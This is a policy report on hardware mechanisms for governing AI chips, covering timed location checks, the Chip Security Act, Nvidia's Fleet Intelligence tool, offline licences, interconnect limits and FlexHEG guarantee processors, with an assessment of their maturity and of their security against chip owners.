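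Making a reply faster than usual is harder but possible. A round trip between Shanghai and Osaka takes about 48 milliseconds over the ordinary internet, but would take under 14 over a straight private fibre. A regulator who relied on the ordinary figure might accept any reply under 20 milliseconds as proof that a chip was in Japan, and a smuggler in Shanghai with a private line would pass. IAPS puts the rent for such a line at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. If an undersea line cost the same, the Shanghai connection would cost between about $85,000 and $1.3 million a month, which someone hiding $300 million of chips could afford. Setting the limit by the speed of light in fibre would prevent this, but would also reject more honest owners.

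Any version of the scheme is harder to apply near borders. The Polish city of Gdansk is only about 100 km from Russia's Kaliningrad region, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within about 0.7 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in Kaliningrad. Seoul is even closer to North Korea. Officials could put several landmarks in such cities or send inspectors.

The most thorough way to cheat is to extract a chip's private key. A cheap computer in Singapore could then sign replies for a chip in Shenzhen, and timing the replies wouldn't reveal it. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says that Nvidia puts the key on the chip itself, where removing it would take highly specialised tools. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying each chip by small physical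 quirks instead, which are harder for a thief to copy than a number. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

### Chips that don't answer

A chip in a crate, a warehouse or a server that is switched off can't reply to a location check. Avellar and Grunewald count this as a main limitation, since smugglers can divert chips before anyone installs them. US officials have tried to cover part of the journey by hiding trackers in the packaging of some server shipments, according to a Reuters report in Windows Central's *Nvidia’s H20 AI GPUs in the spotlight*. These trackers can't locate the servers once they are separated from the packaging.

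A smuggler can therefore take the chips to China and block the messages, which is much easier than using private fibre lines. For the scheme to work, someone has to investigate when chips stop responding, and that requires a registry of which chips each buyer has and where they should be. Some chips will stop responding for innocent reasons. A study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate a data centre with 20,000 chips would replace about 90 a year, so a smuggler could pass off a few missing chips as breakdowns but not thousands.

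Data-centre operators would also have to cooperate by letting the landmarks' messages through their firewalls, which normally block unexpected messages from outside. Networks sometimes have problems for a few hours, so the design paper based on interviews recommends flagging a chip only after a pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days.

When a chip fails the test or stops responding, someone has to follow up. Avellar and Grunewald describe video inspections in which an auditor tells staff to do unpredictable things, to check that the video is live. They also suggest requiring owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to the nearest US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had sent the chips to China would struggle to get them back in time.

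Inspectors can also be fooled. American prosecutors have charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, the group set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers for inspectors to count, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A dummy server has no private key, so it could not have answered a landmark. This is a strong reason to use timed replies alongside visits, even though timed replies have many weaknesses too.

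### From prototype to Nvidia's software

Engineers have already built a version for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary and give no accuracy figures, so this prototype shows that the chip can take part in the exchange, but not how well the method would work across a country. They believe the scheme could be running within about a year. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates it highly feasible but allows two to four years for development.

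Nvidia has since built its own location feature. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had demonstrated it privately. The feature estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and uses the chip's existing security features. Nvidia sells it as part of Fleet Intelligence, a tool that also reports overheating, power use and faulty connections to data-centre operators.

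Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It works with three generations of chips but can cryptographically confirm the identity of only the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older H100 and H200, it falls short of what IAPS proposed, although IAPS thought the H100 had the necessary security hardware.

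Customers install Nvidia's monitoring software themselves and can inspect its code. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that the software was unlikely to stop much smuggling because an operator with something to hide could decline to use it.

Nvidia has started to change that. In November 2026 it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they want to become official partners, which gives them easier access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang appeared before a Senate committee, it extended the requirement to some specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, which will use the tool to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia also promised to check customers'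 sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

This makes the software much more useful, because Nvidia knows how many chips it sold to each partner. If a partner bought 10,000 chips and the software shows only 7,000, Nvidia can ask about the other 3,000. But the tool covers only a little over 100,000 GPUs so far, and BIS approved nearly nine times that many chips for sale to China alone. Smugglers also tend to buy through shell companies and resellers rather than official partners. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not announced any penalty for companies that refuse.

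Huang has defended Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. A count on one day doesn't show where the chips were a week later, but regular timed replies from the chips would.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

American officials were interested in timed replies before Congress was. Some foreign data-centre operators could get easier access to chips under the diffusion rule, which the Trump administration later withdrew, if they could verify that the chips had stayed in the right country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that the rule named delay-based verification as one way to do this.

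Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their version the same month, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill covers the export categories for advanced AI chips and computers that contain them, and it would order the Commerce Department to require "chip security mechanisms" that verify location before companies may export these products.

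The term covers several methods. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists export certificates, regular check-ins with a server and software that authenticates a chip as possible mechanisms. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the bill, summarised in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), exporters could choose among inspections, sworn statements from companies and timed signals from the chip. Avellar and Grunewald quote the bill as calling for "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". That wording seems to rule out demanding a feature that only future chips could have.

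The Act also gives the Commerce Department a lot of discretion. If officials accept sworn statements, the Act will add little, because a company willing to build dummy servers will also sign a false form. Timed signals would be the hardest option to evade, according to MIT Technology Review, and a September study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also found them the cheapest. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that location verification will be the main technique, though GeoComply sells geolocation services and would benefit if it were.

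Exporters would also have to tell the government about credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips, and the Commerce Department would study further safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says the bill responded partly to a congressional report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had used restricted Nvidia chips.

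The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the measure has survived negotiations between the two chambers with few changes.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

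Nvidia seems to have been less worried in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

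Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone is weak evidence. But he is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, and he was saying the same thing long before the scandal at Nvidia. In May 2025 he told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts agreed. The best support for his account is that Nvidia later built the software and made some customers use it.

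The trade association still has a point about testing. Nvidia has shown that it can estimate the location of chips whose owners have installed its software. But nobody has published a trial in which a skilled team tries to make thousands of chips in one country appear to be in another, or a count of how many honest data centres in Malaysia would fail a location check on an ordinary day. A government could run both tests for much less than the cost of the landmark network, and should do so before penalising anyone for a slow reply.

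The burden on law-abiding companies depends heavily on how well the system works. If it works well, they only have to open a firewall port. If it wrongly flags half of their chips, they will spend a lot of time answering letters from regulators. Nvidia also argues that the problem is too small to justify the trouble. In October it described the diversion that authorities and the press had found as "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has. Location checks would help to show whether that is true.

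### Back doors and kill switches

Nvidia's public objection in 2025 was mainly about security. In August, a week after the Chinese government summoned the company to explain American tracking proposals, Nvidia published a blog post in English and Chinese saying that its chips contained no back doors or kill switches. It told American policymakers that such features would be a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors, Taipei Times (2025) reported.

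In a timed location check, the landmark sends the chip a random number, receives a signature, and uses the delay to estimate how far away the chip is. The check doesn't need access to the owner's models or data, and it doesn't let anyone disable the chip remotely, as a kill switch would. Any new code that accepts messages from the internet could contain a bug, but engineers can keep this code very small and publish it for inspection.

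*The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics by the Center for AI Safety, a supporter of the Act, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the passage it quotes only bars interpreting the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. A manufacturer could still add such a mechanism voluntarily, and the Commerce Department might try to require one under some other law.

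Chinese buyers have little to fear from a location check on chips they bought legally, because the United States already knows those chips are in China. They may reasonably worry that a company that can update a chip's firmware to report its location could also update it to do something worse. But Nvidia already writes the firmware, so refusing location checks wouldn't remove that risk. American companies that adopt the checks might still lose sales to customers who don't trust Washington.

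An agreement between rival governments would require chips to respond to landmark servers that both sides trust and to run firmware that both sides accept. A network that Nvidia runs for the US Commerce Department would not qualify.

If a chip turned up in Shenzhen, officials could trace the company that first bought it, refuse that company more chips and prosecute anyone they could reach, but the Act would not let them disable the chip. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would go further by requiring each advanced chip to verify its licence before it could come online.

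## Can a chip enforce limits on its own use?

Some chips already enforce limits on their own use. An H100 won't start if its firmware lacks a valid signature, and Intel's On Demand scheme keeps certain functions of a processor locked until the customer buys a licence. The check that Congressman Foster wants to require would use similar cryptography to keep a whole AI chip idle. It would have to withstand more determined attacks, because a smuggler with thousands of AI chips has far more to gain from breaking a lock than Intel's customers do.

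Researchers have designed licences that limit how long a chip can run, limits on how many chips can work together, and a separate processor that would check the work the chips do. Most of these are still only designs, though in 2026 engineers tested, on small systems, limits on communication between chips.

### Licences that run out

In January 2024, RAND researchers and CNAS each proposed offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence from a regulator. A few months later, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) described a minimal version that a chip company might deliver as a firmware update.

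The licence is a small file. It contains the identity number of one chip, a serial number for the licence and an amount of work. The regulator signs the file with its private key, and the chip's firmware holds the matching public key. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory and checks that:

- the signature is genuine
- the identity number is its own
- the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used
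- the amount of work is a sensible number

If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence's serial number, adds the licensed amount of computing to its allowance and runs normally. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no computing. The signature stops owners from writing their own licences, the identity number stops them from copying one licence onto many chips, and the serial number stops them from using a licence twice on the same chip. Owners can request licences by email and load them by hand, so the chips don't need an internet connection.

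A chip that does 10^15 FLOP per second would use up a licence for 10^21 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 40% of that speed, the licence would last 29 days. Petrie prefers to count clock cycles, which pass at a fairly steady rate however busy the chip is, so the licence works almost like a time limit. This measures a training run poorly but is a good way to switch chips on and off. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which is just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

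O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could count, including energy, memory transfers and traffic between chips. A licence that counted traffic between chips would run out much faster during training than during inference, so a regulator could restrict training with little effect on inference. The chip could also slow down when its licence runs out instead of stopping completely. The August 2024 group left open which quantity to count, and researchers still haven't settled it. Petrie's 2024 design counts cycles, and a later design counts operations.

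The group also asked how much work each licence should allow. With short licences, a regulator can halt chips quickly in an emergency by refusing to renew, but owners have to renew more often. The chip's memory also limits how short licences can be. To block reuse, the chip has to store the last serial number somewhere its owner can't rewrite. Petrie suggests tiny fuses that the chip can burn but nobody can restore, and guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it has 100 and burns one per licence, each licence has to last about 18 days to cover a five-year life. In this design a chip also loses the rest of its licence when it powers off, so a server that restarted every week would use up all 100 fuses in less than two years.

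Alternatively, the chip can generate a random number each time it starts, and the regulator can sign a licence valid only for that number. This needs no fuses, but somebody has to contact the regulator after every power cut.

Under any of these versions, the regulator disables a chip by no longer issuing licences for it, without having to send it a signal. This works even on a smuggled chip in an unknown building with no internet connection. It also means that chips stop by default if the regulator's systems fail. If someone destroyed every copy of the regulator's private key, the licensed chips would never run again. A thief with a copy of the key could license any chip in the world. The obvious precautions are to keep backups in several places, use different keys for different batches of chips, and require several regulators to sign each licence.

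Owners could also hoard licences. Ten unused licences of 18 days each would let a data centre ignore a shutdown for six months. The regulator could demand signed proof that a chip has used its previous licence before issuing the next.

Unlike most other mechanisms, the firmware version might work on chips already sold. Petrie reads Nvidia's product documents as implying that the H100 has the necessary security features, including a stored minimum version number that prevents owners from going back to older firmware. However, owners would have to install the update. A regulator could make installation a condition of buying more chips, or Nvidia could make it a condition of the warranty, but neither would persuade owners whose chips are already in China. A mistake in the first release would also be hard to correct, because an owner who exploited it could decline later updates.

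*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, also recommends firmware licences but says they are "not intended to achieve perfect security". It presents them as a way, alongside export controls, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. That seems the right standard for judging firmware licences.

### Thousands of small locks

Firmware concentrates the licence check in a few places, so an attacker who gets around one of them may unlock the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the check across the chip in thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as steering data left or right. It generates its own random number, needs its own licence and stops the operation when the licence's allowance runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without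 damaging the circuits around them.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The blocks could also differ, in case someone breaks one type of cryptography. One variant uses no cryptography. The block holds 10,000 secret bits that the regulator also knows, and for each licence it randomly picks 50 that the regulator must supply. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an eavesdropper might have learned half of the secret bits, and so would have to guess about 25 of any 50. That would take around 33 million attempts, or about a year for that block if it accepts one attempt per second.

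The August 2024 group had asked how a licensing system could work for hundreds of thousands of chips. Cryptography is the easy part of the firmware design, because weekly licences for 20 million chips would take 33 signatures a second, which one ordinary server can produce. Licensing thousands of blocks on each chip would take many more. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences a day for every block. The regulator would then have to produce about 23,000 signatures a second on machines secure enough to hold the most valuable key in the industry. Each chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers at a time, and a company that keeps its data centre off the internet to protect its secrets might reasonably want proof that the numbers are random.

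Nobody has put security blocks into an AI chip, and doing so would mean waiting for a new generation of chips. Both off switches also control whether a chip runs but not what it does, so an owner with 100,000 licensed chips could train anything.

### Limits on joining chips

Other designs would let a customer run AI models but not train the largest ones. They depend on chips having to communicate more when training those models than when running models.

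In ordinary training, copies of the model in different parts of a cluster learn from different data, then combine their updates before continuing. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, each exchange moves 2 terabytes. A link of 400 gigabits per second can carry that in 40 seconds, while a 1-gigabit link takes about 4.4 hours. If the training run has 100,000 exchanges, that comes to 46 days of communication on the fast link and about 50 years on the slow one. (Real clusters use many fast links side by side, so they do much better than 46 days.)

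Groups of chips exchange far less data when serving a finished model than when training one, because copies that are answering customers have no updates to combine. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that each group of chips training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, would exchange roughly 100 gigabytes per second with the others. A rack of 72 chips serving the same model would need only about 1 megabyte per second.

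The fixed set uses this gap by putting chips in a sealed pod with fast links inside and slow links to the outside. Each chip's root of trust would check that the chip is connected only to approved chips, and would disable it if someone altered the firmware or added chips to the pod. Under the adjustable cap, each chip would have a cryptographic identity and exchange data only with chips whose identities it has checked, up to a number that the regulator sets. The regulator could raise the number for a developer it trusts, or lower it, which would make the chips drop connections.

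A cap of this kind is hard to define because groups of chips can overlap. If each chip can communicate with 255 others, data can pass from one group to the next until it has crossed a cluster of any size. Enforcing the cap therefore requires tracking the whole network, and O'Gara and colleagues found no ideal place to do this. Cluster-management software can monitor every connection, but the cluster's owner controls the software. Network cards and switches are harder to tamper with, but each can detect only the devices next to it.

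Encrypted interconnect is the most developed answer. Every chip encrypts what it sends, so the data is useless to any chip without the key. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how a cluster would form:

1. The operator declares the plan of the whole network, with the identity of every device in it.
2. A security processor beside each chip works out from the plan which devices its chip will send data to, and asks an outside authority to approve them.
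3. The authority returns a certificate and the public keys of the approved devices.
4. The processor generates a random key for its chip's outgoing data, encrypts that key separately for each approved device and sends it to them.
5. The receiving devices decrypt the key and use it to read the data.

Because the authority sees the full plan first, overlapping groups can no longer get around the cap. The authority can also approve a replacement chip by issuing keys for it. In another version, the processors look up public keys in a local list, which removes the dependence on an outside authority but gives up that authority's control.

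Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, would take about 3% of an H100's capacity if the chip used its ordinary computing circuits. Dedicated circuits could do it more efficiently. AI companies have their own reason to want this encryption, since it protects a model's weights from anyone who taps the cables.

Encryption doesn't help against a chip that has a valid key and misuses it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised chips could carry combined updates between pods meant to be separate. This makes limits on joining chips more fragile than licences. Running 10,000 chips without licences requires breaking the lock on all 10,000, but linking pods may require breaking only a few.

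### Broken chips

The August 2024 group recognized that broken chips are a problem for the fixed set, but gave no figure for how often chips fail. Technicians at the American supercomputing centre replaced 0.45% of GPUs each year, which is a low estimate of the failure rate. At that rate, about two-thirds of pods with 256 chips would lose at least one in the first year, and the average pod would lose about six in five years.

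Whether a pod can work around a missing chip depends on how its chips are linked. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, the chips connect through central switches, so the rest can keep working fairly easily. Google connects its chips in a grid, where losing one chip disrupts the routes between others.

Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips from the start, as makers of solid-state drives include spare memory. Their proposal is for FlexHEG's sealed cases, but it would suit the fixed set too. At a failure rate of 0.45% a year, 12 spares would keep about 99% of pods at 256 working chips for five years. At 2% a year, it would take about 40 spares to achieve the same result, adding nearly a sixth to the cost of the chips. Spares don't help if a switch or a cable fails, and the manufacturer has to guess the failure rate before anyone has used the chips for five years.

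So pods still need a secure way to admit a new part. Encrypted interconnect could provide one, as long as the authority can tell a replacement from an addition, for instance by requiring the operator to return the failed chip.

### Testing the limits

Sarbakysh and Moskvin compared the traffic from training and running models on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training two small language models sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes per second, over 100,000 times less. Generating images came closest to causing a false alarm, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second against their chosen limit of 1 megabyte per second. Loading a model onto the chips went over the limit, so a real system would need an exception for that.

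These results support the basic idea, but the test used only four chips, which can't show how a production cluster behaves. Leading companies may also run models in ways that need much more traffic. The monitoring software ran on the machines being inspected, a setup the researchers call "trivially spoofable". They report that the company Amodo has separately built a version that uses programmable network cards to limit the bandwidth of each tray of chips. This moves the limit out of the main server's software, a step towards answering the workshop's question about where to enforce it.

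Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* addresses another of the workshop's questions, how large a pod should be. It proposes giving each pod just enough chips, memory and outside bandwidth to run models up to a fixed size. For a model as large as Anthropic's Fable, which Lucid estimates at 6 trillion weights, a pod might be a rack of 72 GPUs. Even if each GPU were five times as fast as an H100, one rack would need over two years to do 10^25 FLOP. But models have been growing, and a pod large enough to run the next generation will also be able to do more training by itself.

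### Training with less communication

The most serious technical threat to these limits comes from training methods that need less communication between chips. Each group of chips works by itself for a long stretch, and the groups combine their results only occasionally. Developers have legitimate reasons to want this, such as training one model in several data centres at once. The best-known example is DiLoCo, published in 2023.

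If pods combined their results 300 times less often, the 50 years of communication on a 1-gigabit link would shrink to two months. A bandwidth limit that looked prohibitive for ordinary training would then be only an inconvenience.

Defenders of interconnect limits answer that the limit can be much lower than 1 gigabit per second, because inference needs so little bandwidth. At 1 megabyte per second, exchanging 2 terabytes once takes 23 days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried a simple version of DiLoCo on their four chips. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the occasional bursts were still thousands of times larger than the traffic from answering text questions, and the monitor flagged them. A developer could also train for longer to make up for slow links, but the researchers think sensible limits would slow training about a hundredfold, which few developers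 would accept.

This is a fair answer for today's methods, but it assumes that the gap between training and inference stays wide, and researchers working on distributed training are trying to narrow it. It also covers only training that updates all of a model's weights from a large body of data. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference, and some methods adjust only a small part of the model, so both can need much less traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether interconnect limits would stop either.

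### FlexHEG

Checking that a licence is valid or that a link is within its limit doesn't depend on what the chip is computing. FlexHEG, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would check the computation itself. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to get around the check, even by physically tampering with the chip, without leaving the chip permanently unusable. It also required that officials be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) widened the definition and made enforcement optional.

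The device has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer between the AI chip and everything else. It can read the data and instructions that go in and out, encrypt the data, and sign statements about it. The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for the processor is the network interface controller, the card that connects chips to the rest of the cluster, because another company could replace the card without redesigning the AI chip.

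A guarantee processor can check an AI chip's work by repeating a random sample of its calculations and comparing the results, instead of relying on the chip's own reports. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 192 main computing units, so a guarantee processor with 1/192 of the chip's power could keep up with one unit at a time and switch between units unpredictably. The owner would get a signed certificate stating, for example, that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, without having to disclose the exact figure or the training data.

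Petrie and Aarne work this example out in detail. Meters on individual chips don't show a regulator which model the work went into, and their method solves this problem. Each guarantee processor keeps a log of how much computing every chip has contributed to the data it holds. Whenever a chip sends data to another, the log goes with it. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log, and for the others it keeps the higher of the two figures.

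Keeping a separate figure for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed on only a running total, B would report 3,000, A would add its own 2,000 again, and the total would come to 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips takes up only about 30 megabytes.

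A developer might still export a partly trained model and bring it back as if it were ordinary training data, which would reset the count. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would require an audit of incoming data or delay large amounts of it for a few months. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 in stages would take a developer well over two years.

Other checks are much less developed. The researchers hope that a processor could eventually detect whether a developer is doing reinforcement learning or has run a safety test properly. This would require an accurate record of every operation across the cluster. If each chip produced 10 kilobytes of records a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second. No single processor could store that for long, so the processors would have to share the analysis.

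### Who writes the rules

The guarantee processor's design and code would be public so that owners could check them for back doors. Inspectors would also open random samples of finished chips and compare them with the plans, because a factory might not have followed the published design. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a device could contain three processors from different manufacturers and act on any result that two of them agree on.

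The rules would change through signed updates, as phone software does, but the processor would accept an update only if enough members of a named group had signed it, say five of seven. Small adjustments could need fewer signatures than a complete rewrite, and an update could change who can sign. Because an owner might ignore an unwelcome update, each device would also need a new licence every few months, which would state the oldest version of the rules the device may use. FlexHEG therefore includes offline licensing.

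A plain off switch treats a hospital's research and a secret training run alike, since both need a licence. A FlexHEG could distinguish between runs, for example by allowing any below 10^24 FLOP and stopping one that reached 10^26 without approval. The owner could also set it up with no power to stop anything and use it only to prove claims that customers or regulators ask about. For that purpose, its case only has to show that someone has opened it. If the device has to enforce rules on an unwilling owner, the case must disable the chip before an attacker can get in, and such a case is much harder to build.

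The proposal's flexibility is also the main reason for an owner to distrust it. After the sale, whoever controls the votes could forbid the work the owner bought the chip for. As a possible safeguard, the proposal includes basic permissions that no later vote can remove, such as the right to use the chip at reduced speed. But if this fallback has a security flaw, nobody can repair it without the owner's cooperation. A generous fallback would also make the rules ineffective, while a very strict one would give the owner hardly any protection.

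Processors also can't distinguish some harmful uses from legitimate ones. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a company looking for security holes in its own software runs much the same computation as a criminal looking for them in someone else's.

### What exists and what is missing

All of these designs start from parts that companies already sell:

| Design | Already in products | Still missing |
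| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware licence | Signed firmware and protection against older versions on the H100; paid licences for functions of Intel processors | The licensing firmware, and confirmation that the H100 has room to record used licences |
| Security blocks | Standard circuit components | Any AI chip that contains the blocks |
| Limits on joining chips | Encryption between an H100 and its server's main processor; programmable network cards that encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second | A limit that holds against the owner, and a secure way to replace parts |
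| FlexHEG | Remote attestation and trusted execution environments | The finished guarantee processor, most of the automatic checks, and a sealed case suited to AI chips |

According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's protected computing mode worked only within a single server as of April 2025. Nvidia had suggested that its Blackwell chips might encrypt NVLink traffic but had published no details. An existing FlexHEG prototype measured a chip's power use from outside but didn't control the chip.

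The 2026 prototypes mainly address two of the seven questions that the August 2024 group asked about limits on joining chips: where to enforce a limit and how low to set it. The group also wanted a way to confirm remotely that a sealed pod is intact. Petrie and Aarne's encryption scheme would show which devices are exchanging data, but it relies on the same untested physical protection, because anyone who could extract a chip's private key could impersonate the chip.

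## Can these mechanisms be built securely, affordably and in time?

Engineers could probably build simple versions of most of these mechanisms within a few years, and the extra hardware need not cost much. Their security is much less certain, because most of the designs need a chip to keep a secret from its owner, and nobody has shown that an AI chip can do this when the owner has a good laboratory. Time is also short, because a chip company needs years to change a design, and the stock of older chips keeps growing in the meantime.

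### Twenty mechanisms rated

The widest assessment so far comes from Samar Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari, of the University of Chester, collected 20 mechanisms from the published literature and rated each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that products or working prototypes exist. "Near-term" means that engineers have work to do but no basic research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" covers ideas that nobody clearly knows how to build. Some mechanisms have an easy version and a hard one, so they get two ratings:

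| | Monitoring (7) | Verification (6) | Enforcement (7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; spotting training runs by cooperative customers; power monitoring; trade data | Physical inspection | Cloud companies refusing service; export controls; licensing rules based on reports |
| Near-term | Customer identity checks; location checks by software; chip registries; spotting disguised training runs | Attestation with today's commercial hardware | Limits on cluster size outside the chip; wider controls on chipmaking supplies |
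| Requires R&D | Meters on the chip | Private checks on a workload; proof of training; FlexHEG; attestation that resists a hostile state | Off switches; remote disabling; licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' approval | Limits on joining chips, built into the chip |

Four of the seven monitoring methods have a version that works today, but only one of the six verification methods does. These versions mostly assume cooperation. For example, researchers have trained software to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Nobody has published how often power monitoring would mistake a weather simulation for a training run, either.

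Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature. In Ansari's view, the core of a treaty system would be meters on chips, proof of training, FlexHEG, off switches, physical inspection and control of the chipmaking supply chain. Inspectors and supply controls already exist. The other four, the ones that would show or limit what happens inside the machines, all need research.

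These ratings are one person's judgement. Ansari acknowledges that they are based on published work, without an expert panel or independent review, and that companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. The totals also depend on how one divides the list. But the overall pattern is believable because it matches what engineers have built. One rating was out of date within weeks. Ansari called software location checks near-term in April 2026, and Nvidia made its location tool generally available in May, though only for customers willing to install it.

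An H100 already has counters for its own operations. Ansari still puts meters two steps down the scale because engineers designed those counters for finding faults, and the owner can get at them through the chip's firmware.

### The owner holds the chip

Chip security usually protects the owner, or the owner's customers, from other people, but a governance mechanism has to withstand attacks by the owner. O'Gara and colleagues call this a different threat model, in which "the users themselves could be attackers".

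Such an attacker can work on the chip in its own building, with no guard and no time limit, and can ruin a few chips while practising. CNAS offers the iPhone as evidence that hardware can enforce rules, but Rohlf (2024), a sceptical essay by the security engineer Chris Rohlf, points out that getting around an export control is worth far more than unlocking a phone. A government would therefore spend more on the attempt.

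Nvidia has not claimed that the H100's protected mode is secure against sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers have defeated similar commercial protections, including some in widely used processors.

Rohlf's essay demands that a mechanism be "near perfect", but its more useful test is how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. Suppose a laboratory could remove the restrictions from one chip for $5,000. Doing the same to 10,000 chips would cost $50 million, take a long time and involve many people. If all the chips shared a software flaw, the laboratory might unlock them all for the cost of finding that flaw. So a mechanism can still work after a laboratory breaks some chips, provided that breaking one doesn't make the next much easier to break.

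A government with a specialised laboratory can probably break any single chip, but Ansari thinks that breaking thousands would be implausibly expensive even for a state. The bigger worry is a government that corrupts the design or the factory, since one change there would reach every chip in a production run. Against states, Ansari would settle for protections that leave evidence of tampering.

### Keys, counters and clocks

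These mechanisms need several parts to work together, and the most important is the chip's private key, because anyone who copies it can impersonate the chip. Designers can keep the key in a small security processor that only encrypts, signs and checks signatures. O'Gara and colleagues favor such processors because they are simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that certain faults are absent, which is infeasible for a whole AI chip. The same reasoning supports the RAND group's preference for simple mechanisms. But a security processor will sign a false reading if someone feeds it one, so the path from the meter to the processor also needs protection.

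A monotonic counter is a number that the chip can raise but never lower. Without one, an owner could reuse an old licence or reinstall old firmware with a known flaw. The fuses in Petrie's licensing design serve as such a counter.

Rules based on time need a clock that the chip's owner cannot change. If a licence runs out on 1 June, an owner who can set the clock back to May never needs another one. Changing the clock would also defeat FlexHEG's proposed three-month delay on importing data. The clock needs a battery to keep running when the power is off, or else the chip must get the time from a trusted server whenever it restarts. Relying on a server is inconvenient for a data centre that stays off the internet, which is one reason to count work or cycles instead of time where a rule allows it.

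All of these parts need some physical protection, because an owner who can open the chip and alter it may be able to get around any of them. The proposals differ most in how difficult the case around the chip would be to build.

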